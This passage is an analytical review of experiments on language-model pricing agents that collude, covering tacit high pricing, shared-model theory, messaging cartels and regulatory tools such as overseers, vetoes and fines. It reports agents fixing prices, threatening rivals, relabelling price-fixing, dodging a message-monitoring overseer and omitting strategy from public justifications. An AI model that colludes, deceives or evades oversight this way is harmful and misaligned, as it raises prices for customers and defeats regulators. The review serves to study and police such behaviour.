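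The result for o3-mini is more interesting because it always found the monopoly price when alone. With a rival, it took 500 to 700 periods to come down to the competitive price. If Bagaria and colleagues had stopped after 300 periods, as Fish and colleagues did, they might have reported high prices too. Customers would face above-competitive prices for about a year and a half to two years if sellers set one price a day, or for less than a month if they set one an hour.

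In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than either of Keystone's, using the first prompt and a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, the average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $0.272, which gives a profit index of about 0.43. If both sellers had always charged $1.79, each would have earned about $0.325, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers, periods or runs. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 seems to collude less successfully than GPT-4, but it hadn't reached competitive prices by period 300, and nobody has reported whether it would after 3,000 periods.

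The software around the model may matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition*, by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), mainly studies a harsher game in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. Agents still kept prices high when, as in the GPT-4 experiment, they saw the full list of past prices and chose a new price every period.

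Bichler and colleagues also tried a cheaper arrangement that called the model only once every 25 periods. Each time, the model received a summary of how its own prices had performed and assigned a probability to each possible price. Ordinary software then drew each period's price from these probabilities. Two sellers of this kind moved towards the competitive price. The researchers suggest that a model given a full list of its rival's prices can easily recognise and maintain a shared high price, whereas a model given only the summary treats a high price that failed to sell as a bad choice and shifts towards lower ones.

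The two arrangements differ in what the model sees, what it produces and how often it acts, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. Even so, an operator or regulator that inspects only the model and its prompt could miss the reason for a high price. Sellers of cheap goods have an incentive to choose the more competitive arrangement, because it needs far fewer calls to the model. But customers may benefit only if both sellers choose that arrangement. In some markets that mixed the two arrangements, one agent kept its price high and the other stayed just below it, so both charged well above cost.

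Operators may also let an AI system write the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model review the records of several simulated markets and revise the advice that both sellers received. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The advice included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding ties, and it also worked in markets whose records the model hadn't reviewed. Total profit did not change significantly, but the sellers shared it more evenly and steadily, which was the main effect.

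The improvement in each seller's profit had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak support from a small experiment. The design also helped the sellers, because the optimiser read both sellers' private notes and wrote one set of advice for both. Tian forbade the optimiser to use the advice to pass secrets between the sellers, but they still shared a strategy. A more realistic test would give each seller its own optimiser, which sees only that seller's records and tries to raise only that seller's profit. Such an optimiser might find that undercutting is profitable, or it might learn to punish a rival that undercuts.

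## Rival sellers running the same or different models

In most pricing experiments so far, both sellers ran copies of one model with the same prompt. Real competitors choose their own software, so they may have different models, instructions and data. They may still end up with the same model, because only a few developers supply the leading ones.

### One model advising both sellers

Two sellers that ask the same model for a price may get similar answers even if they have no contact with each other. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) work out what happens if the developer then retrains the model on the results.

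In their theory, each seller charges either a high or a low price and follows the model's advice. A number *r* between 1 and 2 sets how profitable high prices are. Two high-priced sellers earn 2*r* each and two low-priced sellers earn 2 each. If the prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 2 + *r* and the other earns *r*. With *r* = 1.5, a seller's profit is:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
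|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns 0.5 more at the low price whatever its rival charges, so sellers that decided independently would both earn 2 instead of 3.

Two numbers describe the model. The propensity, θ, is the probability that it leans towards high prices in a given round, and this leaning is the same for both sellers. The output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the advice to each seller matches the leaning. Both sellers always get the same advice if ρ is 1, and the advice is random if ρ is 0.5.

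When the developer retrains the model, θ moves towards whichever price earned more on average. Suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9. The sellers get different advice in only 18% of rounds, so when one charges the high price, the other usually does too. High prices earn 2.73 on average and low prices earn 2.27, so θ rises. If ρ is 0.7, the advice differs in 42% of rounds. High prices then earn 2.37 and low prices earn 2.63, so θ falls.

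High prices can persist only if ρ is above a threshold:

ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − *r*)/*r*)) / 2

For *r* = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.79. Below the threshold, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on where the model starts. With ρ = 0.9, θ climbs to about 0.92 if it starts above about 0.08 and falls to zero if it starts lower. When θ is 0.92, each seller still charges the low price about 16% of the time, and Cao and Hu note that these occasional low prices would make the pattern harder to detect.

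Ordinary business practice may raise ρ, because firms that want consistent answers set the model's temperature at or near zero. Retraining less often can also help high prices persist, because each update then averages over more rounds and luck matters less. Even if the model starts with a strong tendency towards high prices, a run of bad luck could still weaken that tendency. The range of starting points from which either outcome is possible shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds per update, so four times as many rounds halve it.

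### What the theory takes for granted

The result depends on the model leaning the same way for both sellers in each round. If it instead chose at random for each seller separately, a seller advised to price high would be no more likely than any other to have a high-priced rival. Low prices would then always earn 0.5 more than high ones, so retraining would push prices down.

Separate calls to a model are sampled independently, so any shared tendency in two sellers' answers must come from the model itself or from something in both prompts, such as the same news about costs. Setting the temperature to zero makes each answer repeatable, but sellers with different prompts and sales records may still get different answers.

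Sellers can also profit by ignoring high-price advice and undercutting their rivals. Cao and Hu treat such overrides as a reduction in ρ. If each seller replaced the advice with a coin toss just over 28% of the time, a ρ of 0.9 would fall below the threshold. A seller that overrode the advice specifically to undercut its rival would probably bring prices down sooner.

Finally, the developer has to learn what the sellers charged and earned. Cao and Hu note that Google and Anthropic collect some users' conversations for training by default, but the policies they cite appear to concern consumer accounts. Pricing would also be a tiny part of a general model's training data. The feedback loop seems more plausible for a specialised pricing tool whose supplier retrains it on clients' results.

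A revised version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, leaves "collusion" out of its title. That seems right, because no seller in the theory punishes another for cutting its price. The revision also concludes that a market would become more competitive if sellers used different AI providers. Experiments where sellers use different models can test part of this claim, although none of the experiments below retrains the models on the results.

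### Different patience and different data

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested sellers that ran the same model but had different instructions or data. The sellers ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small open model, in the same two-seller market as the GPT-4 experiment. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

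The prompt set δ, the weight on next period's profit, to 0.95 for patient agents and zero for impatient agents. Two patient agents charged $1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. Two impatient agents charged $1.47, and a mixed pair charged $1.62.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt collusion. However, $1.62 is very close to the midpoint between $1.80 and $1.47, so the price may have fallen only because one seller was impatient, not because the two differed. Testing a pair with the same moderate patience would help separate these explanations. Few firms would choose a δ of zero, though a manager might get a similar effect by telling an agent to maximise this week's profit.

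The researchers also hid one agent's past prices from the other, and the average price fell to $1.58. In one typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's past prices stayed at $1.60 and didn't respond to the rival's attempts to raise prices, so the rival settled at $1.55.

Their theory explains why data might matter. If a seller's rival detects a price cut with probability *d*, the seller will keep its price high only if

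δ ≥ (*D* − *M*) / (*D* − *M* + *d*(*M* − *C*))

As before, *D* is the profit from undercutting, *M* the monopoly profit and *C* the competitive profit. With the profits from the two-seller game, the required δ is 0.39 if detection is certain and 0.56 if it happens half the time. Even with a 5% chance of detection, the required δ is only 0.93, which the patient agents had. So the theory gives little reason to expect hiding some of the data to help customers. The experiment hid all of the rival's prices, which a firm could often get from a public website.

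Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient agents charged $2.31, a pair with one impatient agent charged $2.00, and a pair in which one agent couldn't see its rival's prices charged $2.09. The researchers count this as support, because differences between the agents again led to lower prices. But the patient pair charged well above the monopoly price of $1.925, so the lower prices were much more profitable. If both sellers in each pair charged that pair's average price, the profit index would be 0.14 for the patient pair, 0.96 for the pair with different patience and 0.83 for the pair with different data.

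GPT-5-mini also competed poorly. Two impatient GPT-5-mini agents charged $1.05 on a cost of $1, so they earned about a tenth of the competitive profit.

### Adding more sellers

Economists usually expect collusion to be harder with more sellers, partly because a seller that undercuts can take customers from more rivals. In this market, the δ needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.56 with four. That is still far below the δ of a typical firm, so the bigger obstacle may be getting all the sellers to settle on the same price.

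Keppo and colleagues ran markets with up to five patient agents. The competitive and monopoly prices depend on the number of sellers, so the table gives both:

| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.26 |

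The five-seller markets never settled, so the price in that row is the average of the lowest price in the final period. Most sellers were charging more than that.

The paper compares every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. By that measure, four sellers charged 11% too much and five sellers 3%. But the competitive price is lower with four or five sellers, and compared with those lower prices, the overcharges were about 23% and at least 15%. Adding sellers weakened collusion, but five were not enough to make the market competitive.

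The three-seller result is hard to interpret. The agents charged exactly the monopoly price, but that price is $2, a round number that a language model might well output even without any information about the market.

### Models from four developers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is the closest experiment to a market with several AI suppliers. Each market had four sellers, each running the cheapest model from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5 nano) or DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Lee tested each model on its own, every pair of models with two sellers on each, and all four models together. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods.

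The table gives the profit index of the two sellers running the model on the left when the other two ran the model at the top. Where the names match, all four sellers ran that model.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| **Claude** | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| **GPT** | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

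The most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude, with an average index of 0.92. The market with one seller on each of the four models had an index of only 0.02. Across all runs, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No combination differed significantly from the single-model markets on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the four-model market did on another test. There is some evidence that a very mixed market is more competitive, but using models from two suppliers is clearly not enough to guarantee competition.

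Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini sellers always started at $3.00 and Claude sellers at $2.50, both well above the four-seller monopoly price of $2.05. They cut their prices during the first 30 periods and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers responded with a cut 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. Prices tended to stay where they were, usually at a higher level in markets with Gemini. There was little sign of punishment, which fits Tran and Yu's finding that most models don't retaliate.

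In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price froze at $3.00. The agents described this as stable cooperation, but they earned less than half the competitive profit.

GPT sellers kept adjusting to their rivals' latest prices. Prices stabilized in only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. When all four sellers ran GPT, the average price was $2.62, so the negative profit index doesn't mean that customers got a good deal.

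Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, but it also depends on the prompt. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which Lee also tested, in a two-seller market. The model's collusion score was 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another, though with only six runs. Lee used a single prompt, adapted from the one that led to the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' study, so different wording could change Lee's ranking of the models.

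### Who leads and who profits

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high, but rivals running other models often profited more. When two sellers ran Gemini and two ran DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. The six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee says the same order held when every seller ran a different model, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in that market.

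Keppo and colleagues also found a leader and a follower when they paired their usual model (32 billion parameters) with a smaller version (14 billion). They argue that the difference in size made collusion more stable, because the larger model set a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Their figures show only that the difference did little to weaken collusion. The average price was $1.78, slightly lower than with two large models, and the sellers took 458 periods to settle instead of 195. They didn't report a market with two small models, which would show whether the larger model helped sustain collusion.

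The two papers also differ on who gains. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model, which they call the leader, settled at $1.75 and the smaller one at about $1.80, so the leader earned about 15% more. Part of the difference is in how the papers use the word "leader": for Keppo and colleagues it is the model with the steadier price, and for Lee it is the model that keeps the market price high. In both experiments, the seller with the lower price did better, and high prices lasted because the other seller tolerated being undercut by a few cents.

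Tolerating a rival's lower price costs a seller more in the game that Bichler and colleagues studied, because the cheaper seller gets every customer. In that game, an agent whose rival kept undercutting its high price would sometimes lower its own price briefly to win some customers, then raise it again.

The papers agree more about erratic sellers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the market never settled. The lowest price in the final period averaged $1.51 if the program had stopped learning and $1.58 if it was still learning. The researchers suggest that the program couldn't interpret the language model's signals. But Q-learning programs also charge much lower prices when paired with strangers from other training runs, so the cause may just have been an unfamiliar rival. GPT-5 nano had a similar effect in Lee's markets.

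### Which model a firm would choose

A market with erratic sellers may not last, because firms can switch models. In Lee's table, GPT is the least profitable choice whatever the other two sellers run. Customers did fairly well when GPT competed with Claude or DeepSeek, but a firm that tested its options would probably drop GPT.

Gemini also looks better in the table than in Lee's ranking. Gemini sellers earned less than their partners, but a firm cares about its own profit, not whether its partners earn more. Gemini was the best choice against two Claude sellers (at 0.88), two DeepSeek sellers or two GPT sellers, while Claude was best against two Gemini sellers. If two chains with two shops each chose their models from this table, one could pick Gemini and the other Claude, and neither would gain by switching. This combination also has the highest total profit.

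Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance, and Lee always changed two sellers at a time, so the table doesn't show what a single seller would gain by switching models. But it suggests that firms could arrive at a collusive combination of models just by testing which model earns the most.

Bichler and colleagues give another reason why language models might spread. Sellers that used them earned more than sellers that used conventional learning programs, which learn slowly. The advantage mostly disappeared against programs that worked out what every possible price would have earned. In the theoretical study *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) find that correlated algorithms leave consumers worse off, and that firms may accept less accurate predictions to coordinate better.

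Neither Keppo and colleagues nor Lee used settings that most firms would choose. A shop with thousands of products might want a cheap model with little reasoning, but an airline could afford a better one. In both experiments, the agents learned about the market only by setting prices in it, and nobody reviewed their decisions. A real firm would probably supply years of sales data and step in if its agent lost money for weeks.

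### A market with a few suppliers

If four sellers each buy a model from one of three developers, at least two of them must share a developer. According to figures cited by Cao and Hu, ChatGPT has about 62.5% of consumer AI subscriptions, and 92% of Fortune 500 companies use OpenAI products. Neither figure measures how many firms use these products to set prices.

The number of suppliers is also a poor measure of how different the sellers are. Two clients of one developer may use different models and prompts, while models from different developers may have learned from the same texts or from each other's outputs. Keppo and colleagues paired two models of different sizes, but both had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Lee's results show that sellers with different suppliers can charge more than sellers that share one. A rule requiring rivals to use different developers could therefore raise prices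 in some markets.

When only a few developers supply the models that sellers use, one developer's decision can affect many markets. If the next version of a popular model started from higher prices, as Gemini did in Lee's experiment, prices could rise in all those markets without any seller deciding to raise them.

There is almost no public evidence on whether this happens. Cao and Hu report that Alibaba uses a language model to recommend prices to sellers on its Xianyu marketplace, and Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. But outsiders generally don't know which models competing firms use, what instructions those models get or how often staff override the results.

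Researchers could use model updates to test whether sharing a model affects how rivals price. When a developer replaces a model, they could compare price changes in markets where both rivals use it, only one does, or neither does. If sharing matters, prices should move together more where both rivals use the model than researchers would predict from the single-user markets. To test the retraining theory, researchers would also need to know whether the developer had trained the new version on its clients' prices and profits. They would need developers' help, because only the developers know when each model changed, what went into it and which competitors were using it.

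## Sellers that can talk, and attempts to police them

The sellers in those pricing games could only watch one another's prices. Sellers that can exchange messages can agree on a price, and in several experiments they soon did. Messages also leave a record, which should make this collusion easier to police. Researchers have tried overseers, vetoes and fines, with mixed results.

### Price floors by the third round

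Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent said that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would cover which niches.

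*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar cartel, in which three sellers that could talk held their price at 15 for all ten turns, including the last, when nobody could have punished a price cut. Either they had no information that the game was ending or they didn't factor it into their pricing.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching prices are weak evidence of it because competition can produce them too. If several sellers pay 10 for the same product and customers buy from the cheapest, competition should push all their prices to about 10. Agents with matching prices may be colluding only if those prices are well above cost, such as 14, and Anthropic doesn't say where the prices settled. The best check would be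 to force one agent to undercut the others and see how they respond, as in Tran and Yu's experiments.

### Messages in a double auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models as buyers as well as sellers. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each round, every seller could offer one lot and every buyer could bid for one. The auction paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and if a bid was at least as high as its paired ask, the lot sold at a price midway between the two.

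The researchers ran ten sessions in which the sellers could message each other and ten in which they couldn't. All the agents ran GPT-4.1, and the prompt didn't suggest using the messages to collude. Sellers that could message each other planned more coordination and kept their asking prices higher and closer together. Their average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 in the sessions without messages.

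But the sellers that could message each other earned less, about $451 in total, compared with $613 for those that couldn't. At $90.52 they made $10.52 per lot, so they must have sold roughly 43 lots, while the sellers without messages sold about 79. Each group could have sold 150. The sellers with messages seem to have encouraged each other to hold out for prices that buyers wouldn't pay, although the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the differences in price and profit.

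Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the two valuations, as the competitive price. This is a convention, because all five sellers and all five buyers would want to trade at any price between $80 and $100. Competition therefore predicts 150 trades more clearly than it predicts a price of $90. Each trade creates $20 of value, so the sellers who could send messages and their buyers created about $860 out of a possible $3,000. Most of the harm therefore came from trades that never happened, though many trades also failed to happen when sellers had no messages.

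The researchers also varied which models the sellers ran on. The average price was $91.44 with five GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with five Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, and $89.37 with three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asking prices to make a sale. The mixed group earned the most, though again the difference may be due to chance. As in Lee's pricing experiment, mixing models did not reliably make the sellers worse off.

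### When another model judges the collusion

Some experiments measure collusion by having a language model read the transcripts. The post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes tests of models from 2025 in auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents could use a chat channel and were told to maximise their profit. They were also told that another system handled risk checks, which may have made them less cautious.

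Many sellers proposed price floors, and some took turns winning. OpenAI's o3 then rated how illegal each agent's conduct was, on a scale of up to 10. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, o3 itself in 51%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 32% and an early version of Grok 3 in 19%.

These scores are a poor measure of how often the agents broke the law. The post doesn't check them against a lawyer's judgement, and o3 scored its own games as well as the others. Some of the high scores also look wrong. In games where sellers couldn't message each other, o3 gave DeepSeek R1 a 10 for arranging a trade with a buyer at 32 and proposing to "undercut others". A seller that agrees a price with a customer and undercuts its rivals is normally competing. Arranging bids in advance may well break the rules of a sealed auction, but it isn't a sellers' cartel.

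The transcripts are better evidence than the scores. In one, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller told the others that they had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83 and should keep their asks at 85. That is clearly worse than a proposal that everyone ignores, so a useful score would depend on whether the others agreed and what happened to the price.

Agrawal and colleagues also used a model as a judge, but they tested its consistency. GPT-4.1-mini scored 500 rounds ten times each, and its scores agreed almost perfectly (0.948 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement). However, the scores could be consistent and still wrong, for example if the model mistook every deal with a buyer for a cartel. Competition lawyers could test its accuracy by scoring a sample of transcripts without seeing the model's scores.

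### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines. They buy stock, set prices and email one another. In the single-player version, Andon Labs instructs the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year, so the simulation rewards ruthlessness by design.

According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 told one rival that it and another seller were settling on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and invited the rival to charge the same prices. Later models often broke such agreements. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an Andon Labs test in which all the sellers paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself.

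That cent could be worth a lot, because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If three sellers charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns 65 cents from a third of them, which averages about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller that charges $2.14 can earn 64 cents from nearly all of them while its stock lasts. Betraying the other two almost triples the seller's profit but saves each customer only a penny, unless the others cut their prices too.

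An agent can also use messages to threaten a rival that breaks an agreement. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 asked a competitor to restore its prices and warned that the competitor would "bleed out first" in a price war. Few of the silent sellers that Tran and Yu tested punished price cuts, but a threat may keep prices high even if the seller would never carry it out.

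How often models collude depends on their rivals. In five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never accepted any. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

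The models often described collusion as wrong. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might violate American competition law, but later proposed price floors and splitting up products. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. The models often noted that no real customers would suffer, so they might behave better in a real business.

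According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed its models' lies, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours disappeared. In its own test, Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it joined a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

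Leaving out the training may also have made Opus 4.8 easier to exploit. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and agreed to prices about twice as high. The two models differed in other ways, so we can't be sure that the omitted training caused either difference. But developers need a way to teach agents to resist swindlers without teaching them to exploit everyone else.

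Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it usually seemed to refuse because of the consequences. In one run, the model checked whether a tool for reporting unfair behaviour covered price coordination, decided that it didn't, and went ahead with the coordination. This suggests that a credible penalty might deter a model when its ethics don't.

### An overseer that reads the messages

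Agrawal and colleagues tried to police their auction by having another model read all the sellers' messages each round and score them for collusion from 1 to 4. The sellers knew about this and had been warned that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. After a score of 4, every seller was limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session.

In some sessions, the sellers also had a message from their chief executive. It said that management was tracking the average price of their trades and would decommission them if they failed to maintain healthy margins. The last column below is an estimate from the average price and total profit:

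| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Total profit | Lots sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer or pressure | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Overseer | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Both | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

Without pressure, the overseer lowered the price to about the level that sellers reached when they couldn't send messages. That makes sense, because it is hard to negotiate in five characters. Some sellers still tried, with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. One planned to look open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

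When the chief executive pressured the sellers, the overseer made almost no difference to the price. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put the chief executive's demand ahead of the regulator's, but acknowledge that the sellers may have kept prices high without colluding. This is quite likely because the chief executive's message rewards a high average price, which a seller can achieve alone by refusing every low-priced trade. An instruction to maximise total profit instead might have reduced prices more than a stricter overseer would. A regulator that reads only the messages between sellers could easily miss the chief executive's instruction, although at least one seller mentioned it to the others.

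### Vetoing a price

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anto and Vazquez tested ways to intervene in the pricing decision itself. Two sellers repeatedly set prices while a regulator logged their actions, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices. The best method depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three methods.

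Anto and Vazquez attribute the difference to how each model interpreted the regulator's price cap. DeepSeek treated it as a target to overshoot, GPT-5.4 mini stayed just under it, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about the change as if it had learned something about the market. GPT-5.4 mini's response is what we'd expect from a profitable seller when the cap is still above the competitive price. A lower cap might have worked, but setting the cap too low could force sellers to trade at a loss.

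The sellers also wrote private notes, gave public justifications and filled in a flag disclosing their strategy. Sometimes the public justification left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, and sometimes the notes weren't clear either. The flag was the most informative of the three, but none reliably showed how a seller had interpreted the rule.

Even accurate reasoning may not expose collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, GPT-5's stated reasons matched its pricing most closely in markets with three sellers, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. A seller can truthfully write that it is following a rival's price without mentioning a cartel, so a regulator searching its notes for lies or confessions would find neither.

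### Dividing a market without messages

Sellers can also avoid competition by each taking part of the market. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two firms two products and let each choose how much of both to make. The firms couldn't send messages. If *Q* is the total output of a product, its price is

*p* = 100 − *Q*/2

In one version, Firm A can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, while Firm B's costs are reversed. In the competitive outcome, where neither firm can gain by changing its own output, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

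In a typical run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely. Customers' total gain from buying fell to about 73% of its competitive level, close to the 67% that a full monopoly would leave them. Firms with different costs have an innocent reason to specialise, but GPT-4.1 firms also divided the market when the costs differed by only 1.

Firms never returned to a product they had given up, even though doing so would have raised their profits in the short run. For example, if the rival makes 60 units, a firm can earn an extra 200 in the next round by making 20 units of its more expensive product. Lin and colleagues infer that the firms expected retaliation, but the firms may just have stopped experimenting, as the Q-learning programs did.

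### A written ban and enforced fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this market to compare a rule with and without enforcement. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash competed against themselves and one another, with 90 runs in each of three conditions. The first condition had no rules. The second added a ban on collusion and market division to each firm's prompt. In the third, software monitored the market for signs of division and could warn, then fine, then suspend a firm. Each round, the firm received a notice of its status and how to return to good standing.

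Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules (45 runs) and 5.6% of runs with sanctions (5 runs). The average level of collusion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

The researchers reason that sanctions deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability of a sanction, *S* is its expected cost and Δπ is what a firm gains from collusion per round. In the example above, the gain is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356. If the chance of a sanction is one half, it must cost at least 712. It must cost more if a firm can collude for several rounds first. A written ban has an *S* of zero, so it relies on the agents' willingness to obey.

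Only the firms facing sanctions received a notice every round, so the comparison doesn't prove that the fines made the difference. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

There is also a problem with the scale. It measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's market is, relative to the competitive outcome, but not how much customers pay. Four possible outcomes in the example market show why this matters:

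| Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (competition) | 63.33 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | 70.00 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | 70.00 | 1,500 | 0 |

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, each of Lin and colleagues' firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The scale classifies this as severe collusion, although customers pay less than they would under competition. If each firm sold 30 units of each product, the scale would show no collusion, but the firms would charge the monopoly price and earn more than under competition. The sanctions clearly reduced market division, but a lower score doesn't show that customers paid less. A regulator using such a system would also need to monitor total output or prices, or firms could learn to avoid fines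 without lowering their prices.

### What a real regulator couldn't see

The experimental regulators had information and powers that a real one would usually lack:

| Experiment | What the regulator could see or do | What a real regulator would usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Read every message between sellers and restrict the channel at once | Access to rivals' private messages without first opening an investigation |
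| Anto and Vazquez | Review prices as sellers set them, and veto them | Advance notice of prices and a reliable competitive benchmark |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Follow each firm's output and market share every round, and fine it automatically | Complete, immediate figures for every firm and power to punish without a hearing |

The competitive price is the hardest of these to find. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests a regulator that charges sellers damages for persistently pricing above it. The sellers don't know how the damages are calculated and see only the effect on their profits. Another version adds a third seller that chooses random prices around $1.47, the competitive price in the original two-seller game. The researchers know that figure because they wrote the market's demand formula and set the costs.

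A real regulator would have to estimate both. In the two-seller game, a price of $1.79 is well above the competitive level if each unit costs $1, but it is the competitive price if each unit costs about $1.37. Relying on the sellers' own cost figures would give them a reason to exaggerate. If the regulator made its own estimate and guessed too low, it would punish sellers for charging competitive prices.

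Better records would help investigators. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging each agent's model version, prompt, memory, market data and recommended prices, along with how the software chose the final price and any changes staff made. With these records from all the sellers, a regulator could recreate the market and repeat Tran and Yu's undercutting test. The regulator then wouldn't have to rely on what the agents wrote about their motives, but recreating the market would be difficult if a developer had withdrawn one of the models.

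Monitoring can also fail if developers train models against it. Anderson warns that if collusion still earns high rewards, adding a model to detect it gives agents a reason to collude more subtly or hide it. Keeping some tests out of training and changing the conditions that make collusion profitable would be safer.

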